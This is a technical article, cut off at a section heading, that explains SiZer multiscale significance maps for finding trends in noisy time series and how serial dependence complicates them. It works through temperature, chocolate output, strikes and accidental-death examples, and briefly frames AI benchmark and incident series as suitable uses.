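# Multiscale significance maps for trends in AI benchmark and incident series

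## How a significance map reads a series at many smoothing scales

A significance map is a chart that shows where a noisy series rises or falls by more than chance would explain. The horizontal axis is time. The vertical axis is bandwidth, the width of the time window over which a smoother averages the data, so each row shows a different amount of smoothing. A point is blue where the smoothed series is significantly rising, red where it is significantly falling, and purple where it is neither. The statisticians Probal Chaudhuri and J. S. Marron introduced the first such map in 1999 and named it SiZer, short for "significant zero crossings of derivatives". A derivative is a slope, and it crosses zero where a rise turns into a fall.

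AI benchmark scores and incident counts are noisy series, and people mostly argue about their slopes, such as whether progress has sped up or incidents are becoming more common. The answers can change with the amount of smoothing, so these series are well suited to a significance map.

### The trouble with choosing a bandwidth

In *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves*, Kariyawasam, Koch and colleagues (2026) used the median daily maximum temperature across 91 Australian stations as a national series and smoothed the stretch around 2016 by different amounts. With a bandwidth of 5 days, the smoothed curve has many small peaks and troughs. With 15 days, it has a broad peak each summer and a trough in winter. With 50 days, the seasons are still visible, but the summers appear too cool and the winter too warm because the long window includes milder weeks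 on either side. With a wide enough window, the curve becomes a straight line with no seasons.

The number of rises depends on the bandwidth, and no single bandwidth is the true one. For example, temperatures really do rise and fall both from day to day and with the seasons.

For a long time statisticians treated the choice of smoothing scale as a search for the best bandwidth. Hannig and Marron (2006), in *Advanced Distribution Theory for SiZer*, describe a large literature that never reached a consensus. In applied work, people often choose a scale by trial and error. Kariyawasam and colleagues mention one group that started with a 5-day average, found that the smoothed series crossed its temperature thresholds too often, and moved to 10 days. Another group tried 3, 5, 7 and 14 days and settled on 10. Those choices are reasonable enough, but a reader who sees only the final curve can't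 tell which features would have disappeared at 20 days.

SiZer avoids the choice by testing the slope at every bandwidth in a wide range and displaying all the results.

### A straight line in a moving window

The starting point is a simple model. Rondonotti, Marron and Park (2007), in *SiZer for time series*, write it for observations at equally spaced times $i = 1, \dots, n$:

$$Y_i = m(i) + \sigma\varepsilon_i$$

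Here $Y_i$ is the observation and $m(i)$ is the trend, the systematic part of the series. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is random with mean zero and variance one, so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The analyst assumes no formula for $m$, only that it is smooth, so observations near a date help estimate the trend at that date.

How near is near enough? The kernel, a weighting function, decides that. SiZer normally uses the Gaussian bell curve:

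$$K_h(u) = \frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-u^2/2h^2}$$

where $u$ is the distance in time from the date of interest and $h$ is the bandwidth. An observation one bandwidth away gets 61% of the weight of an observation at the centre. At two bandwidths the figure is 14%, and at three it is 1%. The window therefore has no hard edge, and a "15-day bandwidth" draws on roughly a month of data in each direction.

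One could simply take the weighted average in each window. That works badly at the ends of a series, where the window has data on one side only: if the series is rising, the average at the last date contains nothing but earlier, lower values. The usual remedy is a local linear fit. At each date $i_0$ the analyst fits a straight line by weighted least squares, choosing $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

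$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1(i-i_0)\right]^2 K_h(i-i_0)$$

The fitted $\beta_0$ is the height of the smoothed curve at $i_0$, and the fitted $\beta_1$ is its estimated slope there. The analyst then moves the window one step and fits a new line.

Away from the ends of the series, the slope has a form that is easy to interpret:

$$\hat\beta_1 \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\sum_i (i-i_0)\,K_h(i-i_0)\,Y_i$$

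The slope compares observations after $i_0$, which have positive weights, with observations before it, which have negative weights. Observations one bandwidth away on either side count most.

### Which curve the test concerns

Smoothing distorts the curve. The 50-day bandwidth, for example, puts the Australian summer too low. This error, called bias, comes from the averaging, so more weather stations would not reduce it. It also puts the centre of the ordinary confidence interval for the true trend in the wrong place, by an amount that depends on how sharply the true curve bends, which is unknown.

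Chaudhuri and Marron (2000), in *Scale space view of curve estimation*, deal with this by testing a smoothed version of the trend instead of the trend itself. They borrow the idea of a scale space from computer vision and consider the whole family of smoothed curves, one per bandwidth, arranged in order to form a surface. A large bandwidth shows only the big shapes, like a scene viewed from far away, and a small bandwidth shows fine detail. The tests then concern $E[\hat m_h]$, the curve one would get by applying the same smoothing to the trend without noise. The estimate $\hat m_h$ is unbiased for that curve by definition, whatever the bandwidth.

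This redefines the problem more than it solves it, and it can mislead readers about when a change happened. Suppose a trend is flat apart from one sudden jump on 1 January 2024, and an analyst smooths it with a bandwidth of six months. A year before the jump, the smoothed curve's slope is already about 14% of its maximum. With enough data, the map would be blue through much of 2023, correctly showing that the smoothed curve was rising, even though the series itself was not. Dates on a map are only as precise as the bandwidth of the row, which is easy to forget when reading the upper rows.

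### From slope to colour

At each date and bandwidth, the analyst computes the slope $\hat m'_h$ and its standard error, and forms the interval

$$\hat m'_h(i_0) \pm q(h)\,\widehat{\mathrm{se}}\left(\hat m'_h(i_0)\right)$$

The point is blue if the whole interval lies above zero, red if it lies below zero, and purple if the interval contains zero.

The standard error shrinks quickly as the window widens. For a Gaussian kernel away from the ends of the series, with independent errors, the weights in the slope formula give

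$$\mathrm{se} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{4\sqrt{\pi}\,h^3}} \approx \frac{0.38\,\sigma}{h^{1.5}}$$

so doubling the bandwidth divides the standard error by about 2.8. A wider window has more data in it, and the data also span a longer stretch of time, which pins down a slope better.

The multiplier $q(h)$ takes more explaining. For a single test at the 5% level it would be 1.96. But a map is a display of hundreds of tests, and with 1.96 some of them would turn up blue or red on pure noise. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, though, so 100 dates in a row are far fewer than 100 separate chances to go wrong. The original SiZer handles this by estimating how many windows would fit side by side along the series. It begins with the effective sample size, roughly the number of observations in the window:

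$$\mathrm{ESS}(i_0,h) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(i-i_0)}{K_h(0)}$$

For a window that weights all its points equally, this is just the count of points inside. For a Gaussian kernel it comes to about $2.5h$ when there is one observation per unit of time. Dividing the length of the series by it gives the number of independent blocks:

$$l(h) = \frac{n}{\mathrm{ESS}(i_0,h)}$$

Now treat the row as $l$ independent intervals. If each covers its target with probability $c$, then all of them do so with probability $c^l$. Setting $c^l = 1-\alpha$ gives $c = (1-\alpha)^{1/l}$, and the matching two-sided multiplier is

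$$q(h) = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+(1-\alpha)^{1/l(h)}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $\alpha$ is the significance level, usually 0.05.

In a series of 100 points, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 4 observations has an effective sample size of 10, which gives 100/10 = 10 blocks. The normal quantile at $(1 + 0.95^{1/10})/2 = (1 + 0.99488)/2 = 0.99744$ is 2.80, so the map colours a slope only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero.

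Where the effective sample size is below 5, there is no test and the point is grey, because the normal approximation behind the interval is poor with so few observations. With one observation per time step, this rule removes bandwidths below about 2 in the middle of the series. At the two ends, where half of the window is empty, it removes bandwidths below about 3.6. The most recent dates, which people usually care about most, therefore get a colour only at larger bandwidths than dates in the middle.

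To see the pieces work together, take 100 observations with independent errors of standard deviation 1, around a trend that rises steadily by 0.05 per observation. The formulas above give these values for a date in the middle of the series:

| Bandwidth | Effective sample size | Blocks | Multiplier | Standard error of slope | Half-width of interval | Chance of blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
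| 2 | 5 | 20 | 3.02 | 0.133 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.80 | 0.047 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 10 | 25 | 4 | 2.49 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 96% |

The trend is the same in all three rows. The test's power, or its chance of detecting the rise, is close to zero at a bandwidth of 2 and close to one at 10. Most of the difference comes from the standard error, which changes much more than the multiplier.

The block formula is a rough approximation that stayed in use largely because it was fast. Hannig and Marron recall that early versions of the SiZer software could also find the multiplier by simulation, but this took hours, while the formula took seconds. Users preferred the formula so consistently that later versions omitted the simulation option. The formula marks too many trends as significant in pure noise, and Hannig and Marron derived a better multiplier for each row, along with a stricter one for the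 whole map. Sonderegger adopts the row-by-row version in *Significant Zero Crossings*, the manual for an R package that draws the maps.

### Reading a map

The rows usually run from small bandwidths at the bottom to large ones at the top, on a logarithmic scale. From left to right along a row, blue followed by purple and then red marks a peak, and the reverse order marks a trough. Colours differ between publications. Rondonotti and colleagues print rises in black and falls in white, and Kariyawasam and colleagues use pink where others use purple.

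In the Australian map, the row at 3 days is mostly pink, with a few short stretches of blue and red. At that scale, day-to-day swings are large and each window holds too few days to establish a slope. By 10 days, there are long runs of blue and red. At 15 days, the row shows the expected seasonal pattern over the 22 months that the researchers analysed: up into summer, flat, down into winter, flat, up into the next summer, flat, down. In the row just below 15 days, a patch of pink still interrupts the second rise. The seasonal pattern is also present at 50 days.

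The flat stretches are also useful for dating peaks. The pink band around the first summer is wide because temperatures stayed high from early December 2015 to early March 2016. The smoothed curve peaks near the end of February, close to the end of the band, but its slope is not significant in the many weeks before that. Kariyawasam and colleagues therefore use the middle of the band, 17 January, as the date of midsummer. A similar approach is probably better than dating a peak or turning point from the top of a smoothed curve.

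A purple point means that the test did not detect a slope, but the trend may still be rising or falling there. Chaudhuri and Marron show this with 201 simulated points around a known curve that has two fairly broad peaks and two thin ones. Their map correctly marks the rises and falls of the broad peaks but misses both thin ones, which have too little data on them to stand out from noise of that size. How informative a purple point is depends on how large a slope the test could have detected, as in the table above.

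A rise survives across bandwidths if the map is blue at around the same dates over an unbroken range of rows. Chaudhuri and Marron support this way of reading by proving that, for two standard forms of Gaussian kernel smoothing, the number of peaks and troughs never increases as the bandwidth grows. The smoothing works like heat spreading along a wire, which evens out hot and cold spots without creating new ones. Every peak or trough in a heavily smoothed curve can therefore be traced to finer scales. The guarantee does not cover the local linear fit that SiZer normally uses, so an analyst may occasionally see a feature that appears only at larger bandwidths.

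Where the guarantee holds, each feature vanishes at a definite bandwidth, which measures how robust the feature is. *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters* (2014) defines a feature's persistence as the amount of smoothing needed to remove it. Its "inferred persistence" counts only statistically significant features, since a random wiggle can also remain after some smoothing.

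The rows all come from the same data, so a rise that is blue in ten of them has not passed ten independent tests. Hannig and Marron give an approximation for the correlation between test results in different rows when there is no trend. At the same date, the correlation is about 0.72 for two bandwidths that differ by a factor of two, and 0.96 for a factor of 1.25. A tall blue column is therefore mostly one piece of evidence seen at several resolutions. The extra rows do help protect against a bandwidth that someone picked, knowingly or not, because it gave the desired answer.

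The same method can test for acceleration, an increase in the slope. The analyst fits a local curve instead of a local line and tests whether its second derivative differs from zero; Sonderegger's package has an option for this. Detecting acceleration takes much more data than detecting a slope, so a series long enough to show a rise can easily be far too short to show acceleration. As the bandwidth $h$ shrinks, the standard error of a second derivative grows as $1/h^{2.5}$, compared with $1/h^{1.5}$ for a slope. Kariyawasam and colleagues considered second-derivative maps for dating spring and autumn but decided against them because the bandwidths required flattened the seasons too much.

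### When errors resemble their neighbours

All the standard errors so far assume that the errors are independent, which they rarely are in a time series. A hot day tends to follow a hot day, whatever the season. This does little harm to the Australian example, because we already know that summer is warmer than winter, but it matters a great deal when the existence of a trend is in question.

Serial dependence is the tendency of errors close in time to resemble one another. It is usually measured by the autocorrelation $\gamma_k/\gamma_0$, the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart, where $\gamma_k$ is their covariance (the autocovariance at lag $k$) and $\gamma_0$ is their variance. This notation assumes that the correlation at lag $k$ is the same throughout the series. An error process is stationary, in the weak sense that suffices here, if its mean, variance and autocovariances do not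 change over time. The econometrics chapter *Time Series* explains that this assumption is needed because we observe only one history, and can learn nothing about the process behind it unless something stays constant. The trend model assumes stationarity only for the errors $\varepsilon_i$, so the series itself can still rise by any amount.

The simplest model of dependent errors is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

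$$\varepsilon_t = \phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + e_t$$

Each error is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus independent noise $e_t$. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi^k$, so with $\phi = 0.5$ it is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the first three lags and soon becomes negligible.

That looks like mild dependence, but it does a lot of damage. Mikusheva (2007), in *Limit Theorems, OLS, and HAC*, works out what happens to the variance of an average of $n$ observations:

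$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\gamma_k\right]$$

With independent data only $\gamma_0/n$ is left. With positive dependence every covariance adds to the total, because errors in the same direction come in runs and fail to cancel. As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches

$$J = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

which is the long-run variance. It takes the place of the ordinary variance whenever someone averages dependent data over a long window.

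For AR(1) errors the sum has a closed form. If the fresh noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, then $\gamma_0 = \sigma_e^2/(1-\phi^2)$ and $J = \sigma_e^2/(1-\phi)^2$, so

$$\frac{J}{\gamma_0} = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

At $\phi = 0.5$ the ratio is 3, so the average of 100 such observations is as uncertain as the average of about 33 independent ones. Keeping the $(1-k/n)$ terms, which matter slightly at this length, gives 33.8. At $\phi = 0.8$ the 100 observations are equivalent to 11 or 12 independent ones, and at $\phi = 0.9$ to only 5 or 6. Negative dependence has the opposite effect, because errors that alternate in sign cancel faster than independent ones. At $\phi = -0.5$ the 100 observations are equivalent to about 300 independent ones, though Rondonotti and colleagues consider negative dependence rare in real data.

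They apply the same idea to the map by multiplying the effective sample size in every window by $n^\star/n$, where $n^\star$ is the number of independent observations equivalent to the series. A smaller effective sample size means more blocks and so a larger multiplier. They also include the covariances in the standard error of the slope.

In the earlier example of a steady rise of 0.05 per observation at a bandwidth of 10, suppose the errors have an AR(1) coefficient of 0.5 and still have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the slope then rises from 0.012 to 0.020. The effective sample size drops from 25 to about 8.5, the number of blocks rises from 4 to 12, and the multiplier rises from 2.49 to 2.85. The half-width of the interval is now 0.058, which is larger than the slope, and the chance of a blue point at a given date falls from 96% to about 35%.

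An analyst who ignored the dependence would keep the narrow interval of 0.030 and find the rise more easily, but would also find rises in a flat series. With no trend, the chance of a false blue or red at that one date would be about one in seven, instead of the one in eighty the method is designed for.

The corrections are routine if $\phi$ is known. Normally, though, the analyst has to estimate the autocovariances from the same series as the trend, which is hard even when there is no trend. Mikusheva shows that summing all the sample autocovariances gives an estimate of $J$ that does not converge, however long the series, because the longest lags rest on only a few pairs of observations. A trend makes the problem worse, because a slow rise and fall in the data could be a movement of the trend or a long run of strongly dependent errors around a flat line. Rondonotti and colleagues argue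 that no one can tell which it is from a single series, and they illustrate this by comparing a yearly count of strikes with a similar-looking stretch of a simulated stationary series.

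## Australian chocolate output and a strikes series: trend or serial dependence?

The strikes series gives annual counts for about three decades up to 1980, ranging from roughly 3,500 to 6,000. The average seems to fall at first, rise in the middle years and perhaps fall again towards the end. The year-to-year scatter is larger at both ends than in the middle. Most people would conclude from the chart that something about strikes changed.

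Rondonotti and colleagues set beside it a stretch of about 40 values from a simulation whose rules never change. They generated some 500 values from

$$X_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t Z_t$$

where the $Z_t$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The level $\mu_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ wander up and down, but both are stationary random processes, so $X_t$ is stationary too. The stretch they picked shows much the same movements in level and the same changes in scatter as the strikes.

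The researchers picked this stretch because it resembled the strikes series, so the comparison doesn't show how often such a process would produce a similar one. But 500 values contain only about a dozen separate stretches of that length, so the resemblance is not a rare accident unless the researchers discarded many simulations first.

### Why no test can decide between the two readings

A simple process shows that the difficulty goes deeper than a pair of similar charts. Take a cosine wave with a random starting point, plus ordinary noise:

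$$Y_t = A\cos(\omega t + U) + e_t$$

The phase $U$ is a single random number between 0 and $2\pi$, with all values equally likely, and it stays the same for the whole series. The $e_t$ are independent errors with mean zero. Averaging over the possible phases gives the mean at any time $t$:

$$E[Y_t] = \frac{A}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\cos(\omega t+u)\,du = 0$$

The same kind of average gives the covariance between values $k \geq 1$ steps apart:

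$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t+k}) = \frac{A^2}{2}\cos(\omega k)$$

The variance and both expressions are constant in $t$, so the process is stationary, with a flat trend at zero and strongly dependent errors.

An analyst sees only one history, though, in which $U$ has a single value $u$. The data are then $A\cos(\omega t+u)+e_t$, and their distribution given $u$ is the same as under a fixed cosine trend with independent errors.

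This puts a hard limit on any test. Suppose that a test reports a trend with probability $p(u)$ when the truth is a fixed cosine trend with phase $u$. On the stationary process, the same test reports a trend with probability

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}p(u)\,du$$

The test's false-positive rate on the stationary process equals its average power over the phases. If that rate is 5%, the test will also find the real cosine trend only 5% of the time on average. This holds for a series of any length.

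The cosine's period can be as long as we like. A hundred observations of a wave with a period of 400, for example, cover a quarter of a cycle, which can look like a steady rise. The process doesn't have to be a cosine, though. If we repeat any series of $n$ values end to end without limit and start reading at a random place, the result is a stationary process, and its first $n$ values match the original series exactly with probability at least $1/n$. So every finite series, including the strikes, is a possible history of some stationary process.

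A better objection is that these processes have correlations that never fade. In the cosine process, values a thousand cycles apart are as strongly correlated as values one cycle apart. Most real errors lose their correlation eventually, so a long enough record would show them wandering irregularly, whereas a fixed cosine repeats exactly. In practice, trend and dependence are hard to tell apart when a series is short compared with the time over which its values stay correlated, and a series of 30 yearly counts is short.

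Measuring more often is no substitute for measuring over a longer period. The thesis *Smoothing data with correlated errors* shows that, when errors vary continuously in time, no linear smoother can reduce uncertainty below a certain level, however densely one samples a fixed interval. For example, if the correlation between two errors falls to 37% of its value with each additional month between them, the average of ten monthly readings is about as precise as the average of 5 independent readings. Hourly readings over the same ten months raise the equivalent number of independent readings only to about 5.6.

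### Splitting a series with a pilot bandwidth

The data cannot determine how much of the variation is trend and how much is serial dependence, so Rondonotti and colleagues draw several maps of the same series, each with a different split between the two. The reader can then see which features depend on the split.

They begin by smoothing the series once, at a pilot bandwidth $h_p$. They treat the smoothed curve as the trend and the residuals $\hat e_i = Y_i - \hat m_{h_p}(i)$ as the errors. The residuals then supply estimates of the autocovariances, normally calculated as

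$$\hat\gamma(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}\hat e_i\,\hat e_{i+k}$$

The pilot bandwidth determines how much of any slow movement ends up in the residuals. Away from the ends of a series, a Gaussian smoother multiplies the height of a wave with period $P$ by $e^{-2\pi^2h_p^2/P^2}$. For a wave with a period of 40 observations:

| Pilot bandwidth | Share of the wave's height in the pilot smooth | Share in the residuals |
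| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% |

The same wave counts as nearly all trend with a pilot bandwidth of 2 and nearly all serial dependence with a pilot bandwidth of 20.

The estimated autocovariances go into the standard error of the slope. At a given date and bandwidth, the estimated slope is a weighted sum of the observations, $\hat\beta_1 = \sum_i w_iY_i$, so its variance is

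$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_i\,w_j\,\gamma(|i-j|)$$

With independent errors, only the terms with $i=j$ remain. Rondonotti and colleagues write the same thing in matrix form, which is handier for programming:

$$V(\hat\beta) = (X^TWX)^{-1}(X^T\Sigma X)(X^TWX)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ has a column of ones and a column of distances $i-i_0$ from the date of interest, and $W$ has the kernel weights on its diagonal. The entries of $\Sigma$ are $\gamma(|i-j|)K_h(i-i_0)K_h(j-i_0)$. The lower right entry of the result is the variance of the slope.

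The maps also use the adjusted effective sample size, which is the ordinary one multiplied by $n^\star/n$, where $n^\star = \sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ is the equivalent number of independent observations. If $n^\star$ is a third of $n$, the smallest bandwidth that can be coloured in the middle of the map rises from about 2 to about 6.

Since the sum of all the sample autocovariances is no use for estimating $n^\star$, the researchers cut the series into $p=\sqrt n$ consecutive groups and estimate the variance of the overall mean from the spread of the group means:

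$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\bar Y_j-\bar{\bar Y}\right)^2$$

where $\bar Y_j$ is the mean of group $j$ and $\bar{\bar Y}$ is the mean of those means. The formula as printed uses the observations themselves, so a trend would inflate it. The grey areas in the published maps grow with the pilot bandwidth, though, which suggests that the researchers applied it to the residuals.

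Either way, the estimate is rough for short series. The chocolate series has almost 400 months, enough for about 20 groups. A variance estimated from 20 roughly normal group means has a relative standard error of about 32%. The accidental deaths series has only 72 months, enough for about 8 groups, which raises the relative standard error to 53%.

### Why the pilot bandwidth stays fixed within a map

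Rondonotti and colleagues fix one pilot bandwidth $h_p$ for a whole map, so that every row makes the same assumption about dependence, and draw a separate map for each pilot bandwidth. Letting $h_p$ equal $h$ would be simpler, but each row would then use its own residuals. If a rise disappeared higher up the map, a reader could not tell whether the extra smoothing or the extra assumed dependence had removed it.

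There is a second problem with equal bandwidths. Residuals are not the errors, because a smoother removes part of the errors along with the trend. It mostly removes their slow movements, and those are what make the slope uncertain at large bandwidths. For independent errors and Gaussian smoothing, the estimated variance of the slope comes out at about

$$1-2\left(1+\tfrac{r^2}{2}\right)^{-3/2}+\left(1+r^2\right)^{-3/2}, \qquad r=\frac{h_p}{h}$$

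times its true value. With equal bandwidths the factor is 0.265, so the standard error is only about half of what it should be. If the pilot bandwidth is twice the map's bandwidth, the standard error is 84% of its true value, and if it is half, only 20%.

Keeping the pilot bandwidth fixed does not solve this problem. A map with a small pilot bandwidth has intervals that are far too narrow in its upper rows. Park, Hannig and Kang (2009), in *Improved SiZer for Time Series*, identify the same bias in the autocovariances. They show that the method marks many false rises and falls in maps of 100 independent random values with no trend. The map nearest to "all trend" is therefore less trustworthy than it looks, even when the errors are independent.

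### Letting the data choose the pilot bandwidth

An automatic rule for picking the pilot bandwidth might save the reader from having to compare several maps. The usual rule is cross-validation, which leaves out each observation in turn, predicts it from the others, and chooses the bandwidth with the smallest prediction errors. When errors are independent, a missing observation shares only the trend with its neighbours. When errors are dependent, the neighbours also carry information about the missing error, so a very narrow window predicts well by following the errors.

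De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011), in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, show how badly this can go. They simulated 200 equally spaced points around the same smooth hump four times, with progressively more dependent errors:

| Autocorrelation of neighbouring errors | Bandwidth from cross-validation, in observations | Bandwidth from their corrected rule, in observations |
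| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.14 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 0.37 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 0.61 | 1.4 | 26 |

The bandwidths are fractions of the whole interval, and multiplying by 200 converts them to numbers of observations. The trend is the same in every row. In the last row, ordinary cross-validation produces a curve that follows almost every fluctuation, and such a pilot smooth would leave hardly any dependence in the residuals.

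The best bandwidth instead grows with the fifth root of the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance, so AR(1) errors with $\phi=0.5$ need a window about 25% wider than independent errors do.

Their correction starts with a kernel that gives no weight to the point being predicted and little to its closest neighbours. The residuals from this first fit determine how many neighbours to leave out along with each observation in a second round of cross-validation. The method works well in the simulation, but its proof requires autocovariances that shrink faster than $1/k^2$ as the lag $k$ grows, so choosing the bandwidth from the data still relies on an assumption that dependence fades.

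### Four maps out of eleven

Rondonotti and colleagues use 11 bandwidths, both for the rows of the map and for the pilot smooth, which makes 11 maps. They found that too many to take in at once and that several were nearly the same, so they choose four with the help of a residual indicator:

$$\mathrm{IR}(h_p) = \frac{\sum_i \hat e_{h_p,i}^2}{\max_{h_p}\sum_i \hat e_{h_p,i}^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of squared residuals for one pilot bandwidth, and the denominator is the largest such sum among the 11 pilot bandwidths. The indicator is near 0 when the pilot smooth follows the data so closely that nearly all the variation counts as trend. It reaches 1 when the smooth is so stiff that nearly all the variation counts as error.

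The four maps are those with indicators nearest to 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The smooth with the smallest pilot bandwidth often follows the data too closely to be a believable trend, and in that case the second smallest bandwidth replaces the smallest. If the second smallest also has the indicator nearest to 25%, the other three maps come from points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way between its indicator and that of the stiffest smooth.

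The researchers plot the pilot smooth and the residuals above each map. These plots are probably the most useful part of the display, since a reader who knows the subject can judge whether real errors would plausibly behave like the residuals.

The indicator does not estimate how dependent the errors are, because the residuals also contain ordinary noise. A series of independent values with no trend has an indicator of about 0.75 at a pilot bandwidth of only 2.

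The researchers simulated a series of 200 values from a straight line, a wave with a period of 40 and errors with an autocorrelation of 0.97 between neighbours, then removed the line. With the smallest pilot bandwidth, many peaks and valleys are significant at most bandwidths. From the seventh pilot bandwidth on, nothing is significant anywhere, so the wave is treated as dependence in those later maps even though it is a real part of the trend.

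### Chocolate and accidental deaths

The chocolate series gives Australia's monthly output from July 1957 to October 1990, and the deaths series gives monthly accidental deaths in the United States from 1973 to 1978. Rondonotti and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern and a straight-line trend from both before drawing the maps. Otherwise, the long rise in chocolate output, which they attribute to population growth, would hide most other features.

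A red patch in the chocolate map means that output was falling relative to its long-run line. Output itself may have been falling, or just growing more slowly than usual.

| Assumed errors | Chocolate output | Accidental deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly independent | Many peaks and valleys at small bandwidths, fewer at larger ones | A valley around month 36; at smaller bandwidths, also a rise near month 20 |
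| Slightly dependent | Only the 1978 minimum, at intermediate bandwidths | The valley, over fewer bandwidths |
| More dependent | Only a rise at the end of the series, at some intermediate bandwidths | The valley, at a few bandwidths and with a vaguer date |
| Strongly dependent | Nothing | Nothing |

The 1978 minimum is a fall followed by a rise, centred on about April of that year. It remains significant if we assume a little serial dependence, but not if we assume more. The third map shows only a rise at the right-hand end, perhaps the later part of the recovery from the 1978 low. The valley in accidental deaths, around the end of 1975, remains significant for one more map.

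The valley in deaths is not necessarily better established. The indicator compares each series only with itself, so the four maps represent different amounts of dependence in the two series. The deaths maps also use just 72 values, and their $n^\star$ could easily be off by half.

Chocolate output was low in 1978, but it is unclear whether the trend dipped or a run of dependent errors happened to be negative. Suppose high cocoa prices hold output down for two years. One analyst may count that as a change in the trend, and another as a two-year disturbance. Both can describe the same months correctly, and they would disagree mainly about how surprising another such dip would be.

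The maps are therefore best read as conditional statements. The 1978 minimum is significant if errors several months apart are nearly unrelated, but not if they stay related for years. Someone who knows the chocolate trade may have a good idea which is closer to the truth, but the maps alone give no reason to prefer one of the four.

### Testing one named error model

An analyst who assumes a particular error model does not need a pilot bandwidth. In *Dependent SiZer*, Park, Marron and Rondonotti (2004) put the autocovariances of the assumed model directly into the formula for the variance of the slope. The map then colours the places where the smoothed series rises or falls more than that model would explain.

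A coloured point in such a map is evidence against the whole named model, so it may reflect a trend or errors that are more dependent than the model allows. The interesting result in the paper's Internet traffic examples is the extra dependence, as traffic can be even burstier than fractional Gaussian noise predicts. Fractional Gaussian noise is a standard model for errors with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that they add up to an infinite long-run variance.

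Vaughan (2009), in *Statistical Inferences and Visualization Based on a Scale-Space Approach*, tests dependent SiZer on simulated AR(1) errors with no trend. With $\phi=0.5$, the original SiZer colours several small patches by mistake, and dependent SiZer removes almost all of them. Dependent SiZer also does well at $\phi=0.9$. At 0.95 it produces more false patches, even though it uses the correct coefficient. At that level of dependence, about 400 values carry only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

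Analysts rarely know the right model, but the approach is still useful because they can vary the assumed coefficient and see where a colour disappears. In the earlier example with 100 observations and a bandwidth of 10, the half-width of the interval reaches 0.050 at $\phi=0.4$, so an estimated slope of 0.05 per observation is significant for any $\phi$ below about 0.4. Readers can compare that threshold with what they believe about the errors, without having to estimate $\phi$ from a series that may contain a trend.

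### What can break the tie

The cleanest way to tell a trend from serial dependence is to use a second series with the same trend and independent errors. A fixed trend would put the peaks in the same places in every series, while the cosine process would give each series its own random phase. Two random phases fall within a tenth of a cycle of each other one time in five, so matching peaks in a single extra series are only weak evidence of a trend. With five series, the chance that the other four phases all fall that close to the first is about 1 in 600.

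Vaughan develops a map for comparing two series. It tests at each date and bandwidth whether the difference between the two smoothed curves is zero, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two separate variances. A map with no colour is consistent with a shared trend, but also with no trend in either series, so one still has to check whether both rise.

The method assumes that the errors in one series are independent of those in the other, which is hard to ensure outside a laboratory. Vaughan's examples include the yields of 3-month, 6-month and 12-month US Treasury bills, and the same economic news surely moves all three. Chocolate output in a second country would have a similar problem if both countries paid the same cocoa prices. Series that share disturbances will move together whether or not there is a trend.

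Information from outside the series about its errors can also help. If each value comes from a survey with a fresh random sample, the sampling errors are independent by design. Repeated readings of a fixed quantity show how fast an instrument drifts. But this information only covers measurement error, and a complete count of strikes has no sampling error. Its "errors" represent the other ways the year might have gone, which are much harder to study.

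Most analysts end up assuming that dependence fades quickly. Park, Hannig and Kang do this openly. They estimate the autocovariances from differences between neighbouring values, which mostly cancels a smooth trend, and add a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}k\,\gamma(k)^2$$

The penalty on a covariance at lag 20 is 20 times the penalty on one of the same size at lag 1, so the estimated dependence tends to be at short lags. The method therefore treats slow movements mostly as trend. It needs no pilot bandwidth and gives one map instead of four.

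In that single map, Park and colleagues still find the 1978 minimum in chocolate output and the valley in accidental deaths, but not the rise in deaths near month 20 or the many small peaks and valleys in chocolate output. This result agrees quite well with the second of the four earlier maps, as expected from a method that assumes weak to moderate dependence. They report that the method also works reasonably well for AR(1) errors with $\phi=0.9$, but not for fractional Gaussian noise with strong long memory. The four-map method also has its highest error rates in simulations with this noise.

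The assumption is safer for longer series. With $\phi=0.9$, the autocorrelation takes 29 steps to drop below 0.05. The chocolate series is about 14 times that length, which is long enough to show whether its errors regularly produce slow movements. The deaths series is only about two and a half times that length, and the 30 yearly strike counts barely cover 29 steps.

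## Central England temperature: a test with a controlled error rate

The Central England temperature record is the longest instrumental temperature series. Its 359 yearly means run from 1659 to 2017, and climatologists want to know whether and when they show warming. Khismatullina and Vogt (2019), in *Multiscale Inference and Long-Run Variance Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, use the record to demonstrate a test with a single error rate for all its findings. If the trend is flat, the test should find a rise or fall anywhere, at any bandwidth, in only about 5% of series. SiZer's usual multipliers limit errors separately for each row, so a map with many rows shows a false rise or fall more often than that.

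### One slope statistic per window

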